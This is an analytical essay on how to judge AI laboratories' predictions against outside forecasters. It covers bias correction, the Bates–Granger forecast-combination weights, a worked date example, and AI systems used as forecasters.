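Someone planning for a new kind of AI may find that a laboratory expects it in two years and a panel of outside forecasters expects it in eight. They could discount the laboratory's forecast, because people with something to sell tend to predict early dates. They could follow the laboratory, because outsiders have underestimated how fast AI would advance. Or they could judge forecasters by their records and methods, regardless of where they work.

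### Discounting the laboratories

The computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued for discounting insiders' predictions in a December 2024 essay, *Is AI progress slowing down?* Industry leaders had long promised that larger models would keep bringing large gains. Then journalists reported that three leading developers had run into problems with their next models, and within about a month many insiders were saying something different.

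Narayanan and colleagues considered two reasons to trust insiders and found both weak. Insiders see unreleased models, but several companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their models, so this gives them a lead of a few months at most. Insiders also have technical skill, but university researchers have just as much, and most AI forecasting is rough extrapolation. But insiders' commercial interests are large. Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling while OpenAI needed money for it. Once he was running a start-up with far less capital, he said the age of scaling was over. Fortune (2025) reported that many other researchers regarded company leaders' predictions as marketing.

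Older evidence points the same way, from the optimism of Tichy's business experts to the launch dates for cultured meat.

But discounting laboratories' predictions helps only if those predictions are consistently too optimistic. OpenAI expected AI to make mathematical discoveries later than it did, and Anthropic aimed for less than half the revenue it later earned, so discounting those forecasts would have made them worse. Sutskever's case shows that commercial interests can favour caution as well as optimism, because the head of a laboratory with little computing power gains if investors believe that computing power matters less.

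Inside information may also be worth more than a few months' lead. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged that events were running behind their *AI 2027* scenario. In November, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration, led them to respond in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

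They had also been forecasting when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's estimate, the whole team expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They may have changed their forecasts too much, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. But a single estimate of progress inside one company had led experienced forecasters to expect this AI about a year or more sooner.

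### Following the laboratories

The best evidence for deferring to laboratory leaders is Todd's comparison, in which developments they expected in six months took six to eighteen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example of outsiders underestimating the pace of progress. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at 5%, and AI solved one in September. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who had foreseen the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

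One such miss proves little, but Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. He adds that some experts doubt there is a problem.

The laboratories could be wrong even if outsiders have been too slow. Their leaders' forecasts about jobs and programming have mostly been too early. The laboratories also disagree. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, while Sutskever said AI that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. Anyone who defers to insiders has to choose which one to follow, and will most easily hear the boldest.

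Todd's own rule is to multiply the time in a forecast by between one and three, which corrects the forecast rather than simply deferring to it. The midpoint on a ratio scale is about 1.7, which would turn six months into about ten. Correcting for past caution can also go too far. Todd was too cautious about test scores, but he thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

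### Judging records and methods

Evidence from other fields supports ignoring a forecaster's affiliation. Burgman and colleagues found that scientists' status hardly predicted their accuracy, and in Meng's comparison simple formulas predicted the costs of five out of six energy technologies more accurately than specialists did.

A simple method has also done well on AI. In 2025 the researchers Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended a straight line through AI systems' scores on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasts with superforecasters'. The line reached the superforecasters' level around late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Respondents to a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat that level later. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said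 About ForecastBench* gives median answers of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July 2026 several systems had matched the superforecasters. Clearly beating them is harder, but the straight line looks closest so far.

Judging forecasters by their track records has a weakness, because a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely by predicting world events, and they have underestimated AI. Many laboratory leaders have hardly any scored forecasts to judge. Knowing where forecasters work also helps a reader guess what they have seen, what they stand to gain and whose opinions they may be repeating.

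### Which approach suits which question

| Kind of question | Errors so far | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Outside panels mostly too low | The recent trend, plus any news of unreleased results |
| Product dates | Companies mostly too early | The company's date plus its usual delay |
| Revenue | Laboratories and outsiders mostly too low | Recent growth, with no automatic discount |
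| Wide use | Mostly too early, with exceptions | People who know the workplace or market |
| Events without precedent | Large errors both ways | Both sides' dates, with a wide range |

A forecaster's track record and methods matter most for predictions of benchmark scores, because the results are public and forecasters soon learn how accurate they were. If a laboratory has already tested its next model, its predictions of scores over the next few months deserve extra weight. A laboratory should also know the most about its own product dates, since it sets the schedule, but problems with safety tests or computing supply usually delay a launch rather than bring it forward.

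On revenue, a company can see orders and contracts that outsiders can't, although its published targets may be cautious.

The case for discounting a laboratory's prediction is strongest when the prediction is about how soon AI will be widely used. Narayanan and colleagues point out that products lag behind what AI can do, and that people adopt the products later still. The technology behind the web was largely in place by the mid-1990s, but developers took another one or two decades to realise the potential of web applications. A hospital manager may know more than an AI researcher about what would delay a diagnostic tool. Outsiders can also be wrong about adoption, as they were about how fast customers would start paying for AI.

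When an event has no precedent, no forecaster has a track record on closely similar questions. AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected a famous mathematical problem to remain unsolved until about 2054, which was far too late, while RAND's panels expected fusion power by 1986, which was far too early. Given such large errors in both directions, there is little reason to rely on one group's date alone.

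### Weighting two forecasts

A reader who has two forecasts can also combine them. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out how to choose the weights, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace much of the later research to their paper. If w is the weight on the first forecast, the second gets 1 − w. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give the weight that makes the average squared error as small as possible. In simpler notation it is

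w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

where s1 and s2 are the typical sizes of the two forecasters' errors and r is the correlation between those errors. If r is 0, one forecaster's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's. If r is 1, their errors rise and fall together. The formula holds only for unbiased forecasts, meaning those that are too early about as much as they are too late.

With errors of 0.5 and 0.8, the results are:

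| Correlation r | Weight on the first forecast | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When two forecasters' errors are independent, adding the less accurate forecast still reduces the typical error from 0.50 to 0.42. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the improvement almost disappears, and at 0.625 the less accurate forecast adds nothing.

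Averaging forecasts helps because errors cancel, so it helps less when the errors are correlated. If two forecasters rely on the same trend and it breaks, both will be wrong in the same direction. Outside panels read the laboratories' announcements, and laboratory staff talk to each other, so many opinions about AI are partly copied from others. If five equally accurate employees of one company have errors with a correlation of 0.8, together they are worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters. Even in ordinary forecasting, a few opinions are usually enough. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a 1978 study in which most of the gain came from combining the first two or three forecasts.

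Nobody knows s1, s2 or r exactly, and estimating them from a short record introduces errors. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that an estimated weight is often further from the best weight than an equal split would be. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages are hard to beat. Frazier and colleagues ran simulations in which the best weight on one forecast was 0.25. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected the best weighting's advantage over an equal split less than half the time, and nobody has 1,000 scored forecasts from the head of an AI laboratory.

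Equal weights are therefore a sensible default, but they can make a forecast worse. In the example above, they give a typical error of 0.47 if the two forecasters' errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the typical error is 0.57, which is larger than the better forecaster's alone.

### A worked example with dates

The following figures are illustrative. A laboratory says that a development is 2 years away, and an outside panel says 8. An ordinary average gives 5 years. But errors in waiting times tend to grow with the length of the wait, so it makes more sense to average on a ratio scale, where taking twice as long as forecast counts the same as taking half as long. With equal weights, this means multiplying the two waits and taking the square root:

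√(2 × 8) = 4 years

Now suppose that the laboratory's past waits ran 1.5 times as long as it had forecast. Its 2 years become 3, and the combined forecast becomes

√(3 × 8) = 4.9 years

Counting from December 2026, the correction moves the date from the end of 2030 to late 2031.

The order of these steps matters. Bates and Granger's procedure, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* describes it, corrects each set of forecasts for its average bias before setting the weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also presents ways to improve individual forecasts by correcting them. Averaging alone only dilutes a bias, so in the example the laboratory's error of a factor of 1.5 would remain in the combined date as a factor of about 1.2.

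An uncorrected bias also distorts the weights, because it can make a consistent forecaster seem less useful than it is. On the ratio scale, measured in natural logarithms, an error of 0.5 means missing by a factor of about 1.6. Suppose the laboratory's waits are always close to 1.5 times its forecasts, with a scatter of 0.3 around that figure. Its typical error, including the bias, is about 0.5, so it gets a weight of 0.72 against an independent panel with an error of 0.8. Correcting the bias leaves only the scatter of 0.3 and raises the laboratory's weight to 0.88.

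The panel's forecast needs correcting too. If developments usually arrived in 70% of the time the panel expected, its forecast of 8 years becomes 5.6. Combining that with the laboratory's corrected 3 years gives 4.1, almost the same as with no corrections. Someone who corrects for the laboratory's optimism but ignores the panel's caution on similar questions will get a date that is too late.

The main difficulty is finding enough scored forecasts to estimate the correction. If the correction factor of 1.5 came from four past forecasts with a scatter of 0.5, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4, and the combined wait anywhere from 3.8 to 6.3 years. Narrowing the factor's range to between 1.25 and 1.8 would take about thirty independent forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, each from a different person. The correction would also be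 too small if it left out predicted developments that have not happened yet.

It is also unclear how to apply a correction from short forecasts to longer ones. Todd's rule adds up to twelve months to a six-month forecast. If the delay is at most a year for any forecast, a two-year forecast means two to three years, but if delays grow in proportion to the forecast's length, it means two to six. Too few of the laboratories' long forecasts have come due to show which is right.

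### AI systems as an outside check

Companies now offer AI forecasts, which a reader can compare with a laboratory's. An AI forecaster is usually a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that leads it through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He works with a company that builds such systems, but he was sceptical of them a year earlier.

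On ordinary questions, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points.

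Several systems also match superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected early in 2026 that many of the questions were about subjects with plenty of data, such as weather and finance. By July, however, one AI system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

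AI systems have not shown the same skill at forecasting AI. They underestimated AI's chances of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, as the human forecasters did, perhaps because both relied on the same public sources. An AI forecast may therefore add little to a superforecaster panel, but it would be more useful to someone who could not afford a panel.

AI forecasters are not fully independent of the laboratories either, since a laboratory usually trained the underlying model. Comparing models from competing companies would reveal part of any slant, but not errors they share because of similar training data. Combining many systems helps little if most are poor. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points a question.

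An AI forecaster may be most useful for breaking a laboratory's prediction into smaller questions. A claim about 2028 might depend on test scores next spring, sales by the summer and a new data centre opening on time. The reader can score the answers within months and see whether the AI or the laboratory is doing better. Laboratories often attach conditions to their predictions, and these "if" questions need more care. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on them.

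### Checking a single prediction

In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal on time.

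OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed. The required success rate can determine whether a forecast is judged correct, as it did for Schrittwieser's forecast about eight-hour tasks. OpenAI said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", and an outside evaluation would make that claim more convincing.

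**Deadline.** A prediction needs a clear deadline, such as September 2026, before anyone can judge whether it was late. Fortune quotes Altman as saying that systems that point to AGI are "coming into view", which sets no date. Readers should also check whether a date is a best guess or the early end of a range. Entering Amodei's "as early as 2026" in the formula as his median would make the combined date too early and make him look more optimistic than he was.

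Altman gave no probability. If by "plausible" he meant 70%, his Brier penalty for the intern prediction is 0.09, but if he meant 20%, it is 0.64. A forecaster who gives no number can take credit if the prediction comes true and excuse it if it doesn't.

The fairest way to judge a forecast is by the same person's earlier forecasts of the same kind. Altman called the AI intern and the AI researcher the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, so meeting the first deadline is some evidence that the company can meet the second. It is much weaker evidence about when other companies will use such systems, and Altman's forecast that AI agents would change companies' output in 2025 was mostly wrong.

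A company that believes its own forecast should be willing to risk money on it. If it expects demand to triple within two years, it should be ordering computing power now, because data centres take time to build. But heavy spending doesn't prove belief, because the money may come from investors whom the forecast persuaded, and a company that doubts the date may still build for fear of falling behind its rivals. Contracts that would be expensive to cancel and make sense only if the forecast is roughly right are better evidence than total spending.
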